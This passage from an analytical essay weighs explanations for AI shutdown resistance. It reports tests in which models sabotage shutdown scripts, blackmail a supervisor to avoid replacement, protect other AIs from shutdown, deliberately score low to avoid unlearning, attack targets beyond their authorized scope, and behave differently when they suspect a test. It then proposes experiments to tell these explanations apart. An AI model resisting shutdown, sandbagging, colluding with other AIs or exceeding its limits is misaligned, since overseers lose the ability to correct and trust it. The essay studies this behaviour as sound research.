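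In other tests, too, unclear instructions can lead to behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Gerson and Aditya's *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a test in which models read in a document that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent their deployment and lead to "unlearning". DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score nearly 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. After the researchers rewrote the materials to make the user's intention clearer, R1's rate of low scores fell to about 4%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero.

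However, the rewriting also made the consequences less prominent, for example by moving them to the bottom of the document. It may therefore have reduced the models' apparent stake as well as their confusion. In a companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the researchers call such changes their best way to test an explanation but warn that it is hard to know what a change really alters. In the discussion of that post, they say they are less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

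### Results from 2026

Newer models still respond strongly to instructions. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown program in 39% of runs when it was given only a warning, and in about 2% when it was instructed to allow shutdown. The test again used a series of math problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania*.

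A second DeepSeek result is harder to explain by an unfinished task. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but could not revise or veto its findings. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that the model interfered with shutdown in 40% of relevant runs without DeepSeek's guardrails and 12% with them. Faisal says the shutdown was due after the model had finished its task, which is when all three models in Google DeepMind's test complied. But the public summary doesn't include the prompts, so we can't rule out that the model had reason to think work remained. We also can't tell from the rates whether the guardrails changed what the model was trying to do or only stopped it from doing it.

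Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the release in September 2026 because the model “didn't quite meet the bar” for staying within its authorized scope and reporting its work accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks. This improvement is consistent with training that raised the model's payoff for finishing, but it doesn't prove that training had that effect.

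The results of tests on the earlier GPT-6 Astra are harder to blame on unclear instructions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran the model in simulated cybersecurity tasks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. It completed unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it attacked targets outside its scope even after being told explicitly that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it. An AI that shared the user's payoff could sincerely judge an action harmless, but an AI with a payoff for finishing the task could give the same reason.

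### Changing what the AI stands to lose

A more direct way to look for a separate payoff is to change the AI's stake while keeping the human's the same. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that does this by swapping roles. A model decides whether an organization should replace one AI system with another. In one version, the model is the system in use, and in the other, it is the proposed replacement. A self-preserving model is inconsistent, inventing costs of switching in the first role and dismissing equivalent costs in the second.

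Suppose Robbie says that replacing it would lower Harriet's payoff by 10 points, but says in the other role that the same change would lower it by 2. Her actual payoff is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the 8-point difference. The comparison is still indirect, because a model might argue for whichever side its role suggests without taking any action to protect itself.

Anthropic tested how its Claude models act. In one test, reported in the Claude 4 system card, the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that the threat of replacement alone sometimes led models to blackmail, and that explicit safety warnings didn't reliably stop them.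 This behaviour is stronger evidence of a stake in survival than the math test provides. But Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal.

Models also interfere when another AI faces shutdown. Fortune describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which, in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash protected an AI it had worked well with, although the prompts didn't stress any goal. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in a larger study. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports interference rates of 38.3% in groups of AIs and 8.4% in control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown looked more final, according to *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news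 report.

A model's fear of its own shutdown can't directly explain these results. It might value the other AI's survival, expect the other AI to be useful to the user, or imitate stories about loyal colleagues. The effect of making the shutdown permanent fits the first two explanations equally well, since the user would also lose more of the other AI's work.

### When a model may know it is being tested

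Good behaviour is no easier to interpret. In a closely watched test, a Robbie that asks Harriet only to avoid a penalty would behave exactly like one that shared her payoff, but it could still bypass her in ordinary use.

Models often seem to recognize tests. Faisal reports signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs in Concordia AI's assessment, and Fangcun AI gives a similar warning about its own results. But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more obedient. Google DeepMind found that in 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite an advance instruction, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may resist because it thinks the user wants it to.

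### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would independently vary how competent the human seems, what the AI alone stands to lose, and how clear the instructions are, because the explanations predict different responses to these changes.

| Change to the test | AI that shares the payoff but doubts the human | AI with a stake of its own | AI that is unsure which instruction comes first |
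|---|---|---|---|
| The human seems more reliable | Defers more | May still resist if its stake is large | Little change |
| The AI alone loses more from shutdown | No change | Resists more | No change |
| The instructions clearly put shutdown first | May still resist if it thinks the human is mistaken | May still resist if its stake is large | Defers |

Suppose Robbie believes Harriet is wrong 35% of the time and bypasses her. Researchers then convince it that she is wrong only 5% of the time. If Robbie shares her payoff, its gain from asking rises from −1.1 to 6.7, so it starts to ask. If it has a commission of 30, the gain rises only from −15.2 to −5.6, and it still bypasses her. But with a commission of 10, the gain rises from −5.8 to 2.6, and Robbie behaves like one that shares her payoff. Researchers could expose this smaller conflict by adding a loss of 20 that only Robbie would bear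 when switched off. The Robbie with the commission would go back to bypassing her if it cared about that loss, while one that cared only about Harriet's payoff would still ask (own calculation).

Two levels of each factor give eight versions of the test, and researchers would need all eight because a strong effect can hide a weak one, as clear instructions may have done in Google DeepMind's test. That study didn't vary the human's competence, although the off-switch game predicts that competence matters. The model would also have to believe the changes. Telling it that it will be wiped doesn't raise its stake if it thinks the threat is fictional. Making a person seem incompetent may also make her instructions seem less clear. Researchers would also have to vary how likely the model thinks it is to be caught, to find out whether it defers only to avoid a penalty.

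### There may be no stable payoff to find

All of this assumes that the model has a payoff and acts on it consistently. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that researchers should think of models' tendencies as habits, because calling them preferences or values can mislead. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) studies a small model that chooses between “keep” and “stop” in written scenarios. It similarly cautions that choosing “keep” doesn't show that the model has a goal of preserving itself.

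Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself rule out a stable payoff. A clearer instruction tells an AI more about what the human wants, so an AI that shares her payoff should respond to it. It is harder to explain why most of Palisade's models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where it should have carried more authority.

Suppose Robbie bypasses Harriet when her message mentions the hotel before the off switch, but asks her when the same sentences come in the opposite order. If nothing else differs and she makes no mistakes, the first choice requires a commission of at least 20 and the second a commission of at most 20 (own calculation). Only a commission of exactly 20 would allow both, and Robbie would then have no reason to choose differently depending on the order. A habit of responding to whatever comes first would explain its behaviour better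 than any payoff. Developers could still measure how often such an AI defers in realistic conditions, but they couldn't use the veto condition to predict what it would do in new situations.
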